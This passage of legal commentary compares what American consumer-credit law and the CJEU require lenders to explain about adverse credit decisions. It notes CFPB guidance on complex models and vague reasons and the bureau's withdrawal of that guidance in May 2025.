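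In other ways, American law requires less than the CJEU does. The commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered, which resembles the CJEU's words "actually applied". But the lender needn't describe its procedure, explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or tell her what change would have led to an approval. An American applicant therefore gets a few reasons with little effort, while a European one may be entitled to a fuller explanation but often has to ask for it, and perhaps sue.

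The American regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tried to adapt these rules to complex models. In guidance from 2022, it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons for a decision. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the nearest phrase from the sample form if that phrase didn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she had bought, "purchasing history" would generally be too vague, and the lender would have to give more detail about the purchases.

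In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both documents, along with dozens of others. The law and the regulation stayed in force, so lenders still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons. But an applicant who receives a vague reason can no longer rely on the bureau's statement that a complex model is no excuse.
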